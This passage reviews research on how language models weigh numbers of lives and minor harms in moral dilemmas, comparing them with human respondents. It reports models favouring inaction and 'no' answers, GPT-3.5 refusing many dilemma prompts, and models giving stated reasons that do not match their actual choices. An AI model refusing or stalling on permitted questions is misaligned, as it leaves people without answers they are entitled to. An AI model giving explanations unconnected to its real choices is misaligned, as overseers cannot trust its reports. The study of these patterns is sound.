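The main results are the percentages of encounters with animals in which the model drove on. These differ from the percentages of animals killed because an animal that survives can block the route again. For example, GPT-4o mini drove on in 98.8 percent of its encounters but killed an average of 5.4 of the farm's 18 animals per shift, or 30 percent.

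Brazilek and colleagues used two briefings, neither of which mentioned animals. In the first, they told the models that their team's score depended partly on whether the models behaved as moral agents, without defining what that meant. The second did not mention morality.

| Model | Drove on, with morality in the briefing | Drove on, without it | Animals killed per shift, with morality in the briefing |
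|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.4 |

Sonnet 5 has no comparable figure without the moral instruction because it did almost no reasoning in those runs.

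For most of the models, a tiny cost outweighed an animal's life unless the briefing mentioned morality. Even with the moral instruction, the rates depended heavily on other details of the setup. Turning off reasoning raised Haiku 4.5's rate of driving on from 4.5 to 94.3 percent. Removing four bullet points about how to operate the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, lowered Gemini's rate from 38.7 to about 4 percent and Sonnet 5's from 17.8 to about 3 percent. These rates are better evidence of how models respond to a particular briefing than of a fixed value they place on animals.

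The researchers also varied how much fuel swerving used. Sonnet 5 drove on in about 17 percent of encounters when swerving used 1 unit and 38.7 percent when it used 8, which is still less than 4 percent of a 208-unit supply. GPT-5.6 Terra also spared the animal less often as the amount rose, but still did so about 95 percent of the time. The fuel never ran out, although this was not predictable when a model chose. Sonnet 5 seems to have weighed the animal against the fuel, since it would have swerved at every amount in this range if it had treated the fuel as trivial.

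HarvestBench doesn't test number sensitivity, because the model decides about one animal at a time. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so an animal's value to the farmer may have influenced them. These results don't show that a model would drive over a person to save fuel.

### The missing test of many small benefits

No published study appears to have tested language models for limited aggregation, asked them whether enough headaches could outweigh a death, or given them the philosophers' comparison between torturing one person and putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. Results from trivial-cost cases can't substitute for these tests, because all three views give the same answer in those cases.

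Research on how models price minor discomforts suggests that such a test would be difficult. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models act as personal assistants and decide whether a user should accept money for a longer wait, a longer walk, a delayed meal or a painful electric shock. They defined the price of a discomfort as the payment a model would accept half the time. The price of an extra hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, the price was about €1 for Llama 3.3 and about €149 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral rejected even €1,000.

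The prices also depended on wording. Llama priced the hour's wait at €0.96 in English and over €1,000 in Chinese. Full aggregation adds up small harms, so it requires a value for each one. If a model's value for a headache varied as much, the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death would change more than a thousandfold with the language. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

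### Why a utility curve cannot settle the question

A researcher could try to answer the question without a new experiment by fitting a logarithmic curve like those of Mazeika and colleagues, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of relieving N headaches. The researcher would then find the N at which this utility equals that of saving a life.

Suppose, using invented values, that a = 0.1 and b = −5 for N headaches relieved, and that averting one death has a utility of 0. The two outcomes have equal utility when 0.1 × ln N = 5, so ln N = 50 and N = e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. This number is finite but more than 600 billion times the world's population.

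In this calculation, enough headaches outweigh the death because of the choice of curve, so the result doesn't show that the model accepts full aggregation. A logarithm rises without limit, so for any positive a it eventually reaches the utility of a death, even if the model would never choose the headaches.

A second curve could match the logarithmic one up to eight billion people and then stay flat. The logarithmic curve has a utility of −2.7 at eight billion, so the second curve would never reach zero, and no number of headaches would outweigh the death. Choices involving real populations could not distinguish the two curves. Even within that range, the headaches would have little visible effect on the model's choices. If the variances in Mazeika and colleagues' formula add up to 1, the model would choose to relieve eight billion headaches instead of averting the death only about 3 times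 in 1,000, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise.

The break-even point is also very sensitive to the slope a. If a were 0.25 instead of 0.1, the break-even point would fall from 5 × 10^21 headaches to about 485 million, well within the world's population. A small error in a could therefore change the apparent moral view from practically ignoring headaches to letting someone die to prevent them.

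A logarithmic curve isn't full aggregation in the strict sense either, because it doesn't count every headache equally.

### The argument by small steps

The main argument for full aggregation starts with modest numbers of people and compares harms that are almost equally bad. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* illustrates it with hot water. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture, but doing the same to 100 people at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse again. After enough steps, a vast number of people are in water that is only mildly uncomfortable. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then the mild discomforts together are worse than the torture.

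One critic replies that small changes sometimes produce a sudden break. For example, a thimble of water will eventually boil away if someone keeps warming it very slightly while adding more water. The argument's defender answers that boiling is a physical process with a trigger, while a moral break would give enormous importance to a tiny difference in pain. Another critic puts the break at the point where pain becomes unbearable. The defender answers that whether someone can bear a pain may depend on irrelevant things, such as the colour of the light in the room.

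Another view, bounded aggregation, holds that each additional mild pain matters less than the last, and that the total approaches a ceiling below the badness of torture. But the badness of your headache then depends on how many strangers also have one, even in another galaxy, which is hard to believe.

These objections make a sharp break between serious and trivial harms look arbitrary. A believer in limited aggregation can instead accept every step but deny that the conclusion follows. On this view, harms next to each other on the scale are close enough to compare, while those at opposite ends are not. This means giving up transitivity, which many philosophers would find unacceptable. It is useful to an experimenter, though, because limited aggregation then predicts a pattern of answers that full aggregation rules out.

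### A test that could separate the views

A suitable test would use rescue cases, so that a constraint against killing wouldn't affect the answers. A model might have to choose which of two towns gets a single shipment of medicine, and the researcher would vary what the people in each town stood to lose. Five sizes of harm would be enough to start: death, paralysis, the loss of a hand, a broken arm and a headache.

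For each neighbouring pair, the researcher would raise the number of people facing the smaller harm until the model helped them half the time. The table gives invented results for one model.

| Prevent one... | Or prevent N... | N at which the model switches |
|---|---|---|
| death | cases of paralysis | 10 |
| case of paralysis | lost hands | 20 |
| lost hand | broken arms | 100 |
| broken arm | headaches | 500 |

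If these harms simply add up, one death is as bad as 10 × 20 × 100 × 500 = 10 million headaches. The researcher can offer the model a choice between saving one life and preventing, say, 50 million headaches. A full aggregator will prevent the headaches. A limited aggregator will save the life, even though it accepted every trade-off in the table. A non-aggregator would not have switched in any of the four rows.

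The chain solves the problem of needing more people than exist. A model that saves one life rather than prevent eight billion headaches might be a full aggregator that gives each headache almost no weight. That explanation fails if the model's own answers imply that 10 million headaches would be enough to outweigh one life. If a model's numbers multiply to more than the world's population, the researcher could still use a shorter part of the chain, such as deaths and broken arms.

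Comparisons that skip one step would help distinguish limited aggregation from random inconsistency. In this example, multiplying the trade-offs for adjacent harms implies that one death should be equivalent to 200 lost hands, and one lost hand to 50,000 headaches. A limited aggregator's answers should match these figures when the harms are close in severity and depart from them when the gap is wide, in the same places each time, whereas a merely inconsistent model's answers would depart from them anywhere. The trade-offs should also hold when both sides are multiplied by the same number, so a model indifferent between one case of paralysis and 20 lost hands should be indifferent between 10 cases and 200 lost hands.

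Researchers would have to check this consistency separately for each wording and each order of the options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that four of five models appeared to have a stable, transitive ranking of moral principles, but only because each model's choices had been averaged over six levels of severity and two orders. In a test of aggregation, the same mistake could make a model with no settled view look like a full aggregator.

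The researcher should also avoid using only powers of ten, because Cedro and colleagues found that some models suddenly rejected payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Each set of questions should include one headache against one death, as a trivial-cost control. Models' training data probably includes philosophers' discussions of headaches and dust specks, so the researcher should repeat the test with less familiar harms, such as a day of hiccups, to see whether the answers change.

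## How the models compare with human respondents

Whether a model's response to numbers is unusually weak or strong depends on how people respond to the same numbers. People become more willing to sacrifice some lives as the number they can save rises, even when the victims are civilians killed in a bombing campaign. Most direct comparisons of people and models use their verdicts on fixed cases, so they provide little evidence about whether changing the numbers would affect both in the same way.

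### How far people count

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma about ending a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B, but can make B surrender sooner by bombing B's civilians. In one version, six million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb, and almost none will die if A kills four million civilians. Unlike a trolley problem, the dilemma usually allows a compromise, in which A kills some of the civilians and saves some of the soldiers.

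Each respondent answered 21 versions of the dilemma in random order, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved for each civilian killed. Respondents thought A should save a larger percentage of the soldiers when this ratio was higher. Six versions offered only the two extremes, and in those the share of people who chose to kill the civilians also rose with the ratio.

Guzmán and colleagues summarized the average answers with a function that gives each outcome a level of rightness:

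v = α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. The weight on civilians is α, and σ determines how strongly choices respond to the ratio. When neither group had wanted the war, the best fit was α = 0.61 and σ = 1.99. If A saves r soldiers for each civilian it kills, the choice with the highest v satisfies

ln(share of soldiers saved / share left to die) = ln((1−α)/α) + (σ−1) × ln r

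This has the same form as the response-curve formula, with an action bias of −0.45 and a number sensitivity of 0.99. It predicts that people would save 43 percent of the soldiers at a ratio of 1.17, 56 percent at 2 and 81 percent at 7. LLaMA's text answers in the study by Yang and colleagues gave a number sensitivity of 0.57, so people may respond more strongly to numbers than that model did. The comparison is rough, because the dilemmas differ and a share of soldiers saved is not a probability of acting.

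The weight on each group depends on whether its members consented to the war. At a ratio of 2, the fitted share of soldiers saved falls from 56 to 32 percent if the soldiers volunteered, and rises to 67 percent if the civilians supported the war. These changes mostly affect the action bias and leave number sensitivity nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.98. A comparison between people and models therefore has to keep details about consent fixed, or a difference in the weight given to consent could look like a difference in number sensitivity.

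At any given ratio, respondents saved about the same percentage of soldiers whether two million or seven million were at risk. This suggests that they responded to the ratio rather than to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. Yang and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the two for models using the slopes they calculated. But a range of two to seven million is narrow, and people might answer differently if only two soldiers were at risk.

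The experiment also had no version with a ratio below one, where more civilians would die than soldiers would be saved. About 21 percent of respondents (367 people) gave the same extreme answer in every version. Those who always saved all the soldiers may have been counting lives, since that option always left the most people alive, or they may have favoured soldiers whatever the numbers. A version in which killing three million civilians saved only one million soldiers would have distinguished between these explanations.

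### Compromise and diminishing sensitivity

In at least one part of the experiment, 71 percent of people chose a compromise. Their choices were also consistent. Guzmán and colleagues counted a contradiction whenever one choice implied that option x was more right than option y and another implied that y was at least as right as x. When neither group was willing, 71 percent of respondents had no contradictions, while simulated respondents who answered at random had a median of 61.

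Researchers disagree about what this says about the mind. Guzmán and colleagues took it as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that an alarm-like emotion makes people reject harm outright, while slower reasoning leads them to add up the lives. Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) argued that the theory can't explain compromises as consistent as these. Neither argument changes the finding that people responded to the ratio.

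Someone who thinks A should save half of the soldiers can't give that compromise as an answer in a yes-or-no dilemma, so a small change in the ratio may flip their answer or leave it unchanged. If models were allowed to compromise too, researchers could detect shifts that a forced choice hides.

People may also care less about each additional life as the total grows. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, because one more candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one. The function fitted to the war dilemma appears to follow this pattern. With σ close to 2, the value of each group rises with the square root of the number of survivors, so four million survivors count only twice as much as one million.

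However, this curvature comes from people's willingness to compromise. If they had valued every civilian equally and every soldier equally, the best choice would have been one of the extremes, except in a tie. Numbing, where each extra million meant less to them, could explain the compromise, but so could a belief that both groups deserved some protection. The gamble already suggested for models, a choice between ten lives for certain and an even chance of 100 or one, would avoid this problem in people too, because only one group is at stake.

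### Biases toward inaction and toward "no"

A fair comparison also has to account for answering habits that people and models don't share. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran four studies to look for two such habits, omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) and a preference for answering "no".

The first study gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models showed this bias whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A constraint against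 harmful acts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole bias.

The bias was very large in some questions about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half of the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half of the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. A gap of roughly 50 percentage points is large enough to outweigh most effects of the number of lives at stake. However, these questions didn't involve sacrificing anyone, and the gap may be smaller in dilemmas that do.

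Omission bias can hide number sensitivity. A model with a number sensitivity of 1, about the same as people in the war dilemma, but an action bias of −4 would choose to act 2 percent of the time at one against one, 8 percent at five against one and 15 percent at ten against one. With 20 replies at each ratio, a researcher would expect about zero, two and three decisions to act, and could easily conclude that numbers don't affect the model's choices.

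The same bias can look like counting if acting would kill more people than it saves in every test case, because a model that never acts will then always save the larger group.

The preference for "no" appeared in the second study, which had 474 participants and worded the questions in opposite ways. It appeared again in the third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In that study, opposite wordings changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media. The largest shift is nearly as big as the 38-point rise that the human curve predicts in the war dilemma as the ratio goes from 1.17 to 7.

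A bias toward answering "no" could look like counting if the question's wording changes with the ratio. A researcher might ask "Should I pull the lever?" when pulling it would save one person and kill five, and "Should I leave the lever alone?" when pulling it would save five and kill one. A model that always answers "no" saves the larger group both times. If the researcher asks "Should I pull the lever?" at both ratios, the same model never pulls it, and any sensitivity to numbers stays hidden. Asking both questions at both ratios and averaging the results gives a pulling rate of 50 percent at each ratio, which correctly shows that the model doesn't respond to numbers.

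In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama, but other companies train their models differently. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and the near-zero estimates for GPT-5.5 in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* suggest that at least the "no" bias can disappear in newer models.

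### Same verdict, different response

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how small changes to a dilemma affect moral judgements. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They added an explicit benefit of breaking a moral rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a personal tie, such as making the hostages your family. They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and surveyed 132 people about 20 of those dilemmas.

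Spelling out the consequences made people 8.3 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Describing the suffering raised the rate by 10.5 points and adding a personal tie by 12.2. Most shifts in the models were between 5 and 15 points, but on average the models responded most to the consequences.

When Sauter and Schirmer added phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life", the models' answers shifted, even though the number of people and the main outcomes stayed the same. A responder that had already worked out how many people would live and die would have no reason to change its answer. The shift doesn't show that the models count more than people do, because it is a response to emphasis, much like that of the invented responder that follows the word "save".

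They also found that models which agree with people on the original dilemmas don't necessarily shift in the same cases as people do. For each of six developers, the table shows the model that agreed best with people. The last column gives the rank correlation across dilemmas between people's shifts and the model's. A correlation of 1 would mean that people and the model shifted most in the same dilemmas.

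| Model | Agreement on the original dilemmas | Correlation of shifts when consequences are added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 0.24 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, has the lowest agreement and the highest correlation. But with only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, and only OpenHermes's is above that. The human shifts are also noisy because there were so few respondents, which would lower the correlation even for a model that shifted exactly as people do. The table shows that a model can't be assumed to shift as people do just because it agrees with them on fixed cases, but the data are too limited to rank the models.

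Other comparisons varied the structure of the harm. Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people about ten stories and found that they judged an act less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. GPT-4 and Claude-2 showed effects in the same directions. In people, the effect of using harm as a means was only 0.09 on the rating scale, compared with 0.24 for avoidable harm. The researchers used only mild harms, such as temporarily closing a park, because severe harms had hidden the other effects in earlier work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether people and models agree about killing.

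Barabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that 1,675 Persian-English bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In the footbridge dilemma, 64 percent of people refused to push the man, with hardly any difference between those who answered in Persian and in English. Both models also refused. In another version with three options, 27 percent of people chose to push the man, 34 percent to flip a switch and 39 percent to do nothing. Both models chose the switch, although more people chose to do nothing.

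People's moral judgments sometimes varied with the language they used. When asked about taking organs from a comatose patient to save five others, 31 percent of people answering in their first language gave the lowest moral rating, compared with 18 percent of those answering in their second. ChatGPT gave the lowest rating and Claude the next lowest. In another scenario, respondents could take their own son off a ventilator to save five patients. About 55 percent of people approved, and so did both models. People and models both rejected removing him when it would no longer save the five. Both responded to consequences, but this comparison only shows that they distinguish saving five lives from saving none.

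### Three kinds of agreement

A model can agree with people by giving the same answer as most of them, by having the same strength of preference, or by changing its answers in the same way when the numbers change. The footbridge results show only the first kind of agreement, because a single refusal doesn't show whether a model would push in 36 percent of replies or in none. AMCEs compare strength of preference, but average over differences in group size. A model's preferences can also match people's in direction but not in strength. For example, *A moral Turing test* suggests that GPT-3.5's verdicts depart from utilitarian standards in the same situations as people's do, but perhaps by more.

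The next table gives invented rates of pulling a lever. The people and Model B follow the response-curve formula with a number sensitivity of 1, and Model A's rates don't depend on the numbers.

| Lives saved against lives lost | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 5 | 12% | 77% | 2% |
| 1 against 1 | 40% | 77% | 8% |
| 5 against 1 | 77% | 77% | 31% |
| 50 against 1 | 97% | 77% | 82% |

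In the standard case of five against one, Model A gives the same majority answer as people, with exactly the same strength of preference. But when pulling the lever would kill five people to save one, it still chooses to pull in 77 percent of its replies. Model B gives the opposite majority answer to people in the standard case, but it responds to numbers as they do: going from one against one to five against one multiplies the odds of pulling by five for both Model B and people. A researcher who tested only the standard case would wrongly conclude that Model A is the more human of the two.

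Between those two ratios, people's rate rises by 37 percentage points and Model B's by 23, so a comparison in percentage points would wrongly make Model B look less sensitive than people.

Researchers could easily test how models respond to numbers by giving them the 21 versions of the war dilemma, since Guzmán and colleagues have published their materials and human data. They could then fit α and σ for each model and compare them with the human values. They should also add ratios below one and test those on both models and people.

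### Whether people are the right standard

The human answers depend on which people were sampled. Players of the Moral Machine and voters in the Absurd Trolley Problems chose to take part, and some may have answered for fun. Guzmán and colleagues recruited through Amazon's paid task site in 2016. The first study by Cheung and colleagues avoids much of this selection problem by using a representative sample, but only of the United States. Most of the bilinguals in the Iranian studies identified as Muslim, and their answers count as human answers as much as Americans' do.

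A model's repeated replies also come from a single source, whereas a human average combines different people and can hide firm disagreement between them. Sauter and Schirmer combined their participants into a single "survey respondent", which simplifies the calculation but loses information about that disagreement. Data like those from the war dilemma allow a better comparison, because each of the 1,745 people answered at many ratios. A researcher could check whether any of them responded to numbers as a given model does, instead of using an average that may not describe anyone.

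Even a perfect survey would only show what people think, so Taurek's argument for tossing a coin is no weaker if most people would save five rather than one. People's answers also show an omission bias, which a model might do better without. But *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human biases often serve people well, so removing one isn't automatically an improvement. This is a reasonable defence of caution in ordinary life, where someone who intervenes may have misjudged the outcome. It is weaker when a dilemma states the outcome as certain, and it doesn't justify changing a verdict because the question was worded the opposite way.

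Human answers are still useful. They can show whether a test works. People barely changed their answers when Cheung and colleagues reversed the wording, so confusing questions are unlikely to explain the much larger changes in models. Users can also learn from human answers when a model's advice is not what they would expect, such as a recommendation to do nothing in a case where most people would act. And because there is no agreed moral theory, philosophers test theories partly against considered judgements, as Foot and Thomson did.

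Models' agreement with people shouldn't be reduced to a single score. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology studies with four models and found that the match with human answers varied from one experiment to the next. Training a model on what people like to read doesn't guarantee that its answers will match theirs. Maier told Dolan that the biases his team found came from efforts to make a chatbot behave as its company and users thought it should.

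## How choices compare with stated principles

A model can choose to save the larger group but cite its members' age or occupation as the reason. It can also say that harming some people to save others is wrong, and then choose to do it. Users often have only a model's statements to explain its choices, so it matters whether the two match. Researchers have compared models' choices with the reasons they give, the general principles they agree with, and the principles a prompt tells them to apply. Courts have also ruled on whether anyone may weigh lives by number, and a model that advises on the law would have to respect those rulings.

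### The reasons models give

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked 85 models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They wrote 640 versions of the dilemma, which varied the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people. The groups were the same size in half of the versions and different sizes in the rest. The models had to choose a group and give their reasons.

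Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they appeal to the results of the choice, such as saving the most lives or saving people who will live longer, contribute more to society or have more dependents. The other eight are deontological, such as treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and choosing at random. When two people labelled a sample of replies by hand, about 85 percent of Gemini's labels matched theirs.

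Samway and colleagues don't report how often saving the most lives was the reason given. They report the balance between the two families of reasons:

gap = (C − D) / (C + D + O)

C, D and O are the weights of the consequentialist, deontological and other reasons in a reply. The most relevant reason has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. If the main reason in a reply is the number of lives and the second is equality, the score is (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.33. A score of 1 means every reason was consequentialist, and −1 means every reason was deontological.

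The researchers had the models reason and then choose in one version of the experiment, and choose and then explain in the other. The table shows the averages across models.

| Order | Gap | How often the larger group was saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the choice | 0.05 | 79% |
| Reasons after the choice | 0.23 | 64% |

When models gave their reasons after choosing, the reasons were more consequentialist, but the choices favoured the larger group less often. When they reasoned before choosing, consequentialist and deontological reasons were about equally common. The average score was 0.05, slightly on the consequentialist side, and 26 of the 48 models listed by family also had positive scores. This description is more accurate than the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontological principles.

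The gap is a poor measure of whether a model counts numbers. A model can give a consequentialist reason for saving fewer lives, for example by saving one doctor rather than five criminals because the doctor will help more people. If it saves the five because every life is equally valuable, its reason may be classed as deontological. Across models, the gap had almost no correlation (−0.17) with how often they saved the larger group.

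Comparing equal and unequal groups gives better evidence that numbers are part of the models' reasoning. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size. Both halves of the experiment used the same categories of people, so the models probably mentioned the number of lives because there was a difference to mention. Models that cited the number of lives more often also tended to save the larger group more often, the strongest positive correlation for any of the 16 reasons.

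Training can change a model's choices and its stated reasons in different directions. Samway and colleagues compared 16 pairs of models before and after preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse replies. After training, 12 of the models saved the larger group more often, three were unchanged and one did so less often. The reasons became more deontological in some models and less so in others. Two OLMo models, for example, gave more deontological reasons even though they saved the larger group more often.

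### Whether a stated reason caused the choice

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer "A" can't have influenced that answer, although both may come from the same process inside the model. The explanation can also be false. PaLM 2's explanation, for example, described its choice as "fewer" deaths when it was choosing more.

Reasons written before a choice can also fail to support it. Samway and colleagues published one reply in which a model chose between saving five men and five homeless people. It called a random choice the least biased, then suggested selecting the group with potentially higher social standing, but saved the homeless people. Gemini listed concern for the underprivileged among its reasons. Another model saved two men rather than two boys partly because the men supposedly had a longer life expectancy.

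Still, asking for reasons first raised the rate of saving the larger group by 15 percentage points, which is evidence that writing something before choosing affects the choice. Order may not explain the whole difference, because the two prompts also differ in a word. The researchers renamed the "Scratchpad" section "Reasoning" in the decision-first prompt because many models reasoned first even when asked for the decision first.

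Samway and colleagues suggest that models which choose immediately rely on associations with the kinds of people involved. A habit of choosing by position could also be responsible. Suppose a model picks the option labelled A in some share p of cases, whatever A contains, and saves the larger group in the rest. If the larger group is A half of the time, then

share of cases in which the larger group is saved = 1 − p/2

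The average of 64 percent would correspond to a p of 72 percent, and the average of 79 percent to a p of 42 percent. On this account, reasoning first would help mainly by making models read both options. The results give this account some support, because models that kept the same choice when the options were swapped saved the larger group more often, with a correlation of 0.64.

Under either explanation, the reason a model states may not be the one that determined its choice. For example, a hypothetical model could always save doctors and then produce a reason to favour them.

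| Options | Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five doctors or one criminal | The doctors | More people live |
| One doctor or one criminal | The doctor | The doctor can save others |
| One doctor or five criminals | The doctor | The doctor can save others |

The reason in the first row is true and supports the model's choice, but changing the group sizes while keeping the occupations fixed shows that the number of people had no effect on that choice. A researcher who read only that reply would wrongly conclude that the model was counting.

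Researchers could also delete the sentence about the number of lives from a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether it chooses differently. If it does, the sentence affected the choice. If it doesn't, the model may have settled on its choice before writing the sentence, or it may have relied on the numbers in the original question.

Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models that had no such training, and the reasoning model saved the larger group more often in all six pairs. The version of DeepSeek R1 based on Llama 70B did so 99 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest difference was two percentage points, between models that both saved the larger group more than 90 percent of the time. These dilemmas involve choosing whom a car should save, so the result doesn't conflict with the weaker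 evidence that reasoning makes models more willing to push someone off a footbridge.

### Principles that models agree with

Researchers can also ask models about general principles instead of specific cases. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Keshmirian and colleagues later gave to groups of models. Four of the scale's nine statements are about harming some people for a greater good, and five are about impartial concern. The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

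The table shows the average ratings of six models and of the 282 people who took the original questionnaire.

| Responder | Harming some for a greater good | Impartial concern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.53 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.02 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 3.64 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 2.42 | 6.14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| Yi 6B | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| People | 3.31 | 3.65 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly reject harming some people for a greater good and strongly endorse impartial concern. The finding about harm is well supported. Four models contradicted themselves too often on these statements to have a meaningful average, but nine of the other eleven rejected such harm significantly more than people did. Strong endorsement of impartial concern was found mainly in smaller models. GPT-4 endorsed it as much as people did, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini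 1.5 Pro endorsed it less.

The order of the answers probably didn't produce this pattern. The researchers averaged ratings across six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the scale, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would tend to cancel out. Such a habit would also shift both sets of ratings the same way, so it couldn't make a model reject one set of statements while endorsing the other.

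The researchers also had GPT-4 write new statements, which three experts in utilitarianism checked. Nine models rated the resulting 90 statements, and their average ratings were mostly within one point of those for the original statements. This makes it unlikely that a few odd statements produced the result, although one point is large compared with the 1.3-point difference between Llama 3 70B and people.

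We can learn little about number sensitivity from the scale. Only three of the statements about harm mention how many people benefit: "several" others, "more people", and hundreds of people threatened by a bomb. None of the three is repeated with a different number. The statements about impartial concern are mostly about what people should give up for others, such as a kidney or money they don't need. Taurek could agree that we should care equally about everyone on the planet and still toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five.

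Whether models act against the principles they endorse is harder to determine, because the statements and the cases rarely match. GPT-4's average rating of 2.04 for harmful acts need not conflict with its preference for saving the larger group in the Moral Machine (an AMCE for group size above 0.9), because someone dies in that experiment whichever option the model chooses. A model can object to torture, political oppression and using people as a means, and still prefer the accident that kills fewer people. Refusing to push the man off the footbridge is consistent with a low rating for harm, since the scale includes a statement about harming an innocent person as a necessary means to help several others.

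The switch case is the better test of consistency, because pulling the lever conflicts with rejecting the statement that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. The published averages combine ratings of that statement with ratings of three others, so a low average doesn't show how a model rated that one. To find a contradiction, researchers would need to compare each model's rating of the statement with its answer in the switch case.

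### Principles that models are told to follow

A user may not care which principles a model favours if the model will apply the ones it is given. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini would do so on 41 dilemmas. The dilemmas and human answers came from the Absurd Trolley Problems and earlier psychology experiments. Each model answered with no instruction about principles and with each of three instructions.

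The utilitarian instruction was to save as many lives as possible. The deontological instruction described human dignity as absolute, forbade treating anyone as a mere means, and required the model to disregard the fact that "potentially a far greater number of human lives could be saved". Under the balancing instruction, dignity was a flexible boundary and the number of lives was supposed to be relevant. Following the deontological instruction would give the response curve a number sensitivity of zero, while following either of the others would give it a positive one.

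The next table shows the percentage of replies in which each model intervened. Engel and colleagues published the figures for GPT-4 and o3-mini, and the GPT-3.5 figures are derived from the averages across all three models.

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 79% | 76% |
| Deontological | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 11% | 89% | 73% |
| Utilitarian | 82% | 87% | 82% |

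GPT-4 barely changed its behaviour when told to disregard the number of lives, whereas o3-mini nearly stopped intervening. GPT-3.5 also seems to have followed the instruction, but much of the drop in its intervention rate comes from refusals, which Engel and colleagues counted as not intervening. It refused in 24 percent of replies with no instruction, 69 percent with the deontological instruction and 80 percent with the balancing instruction. It intervened in 70 percent of its clear answers with no instruction, 44 percent with the deontological instruction and 54 percent with the balancing instruction.

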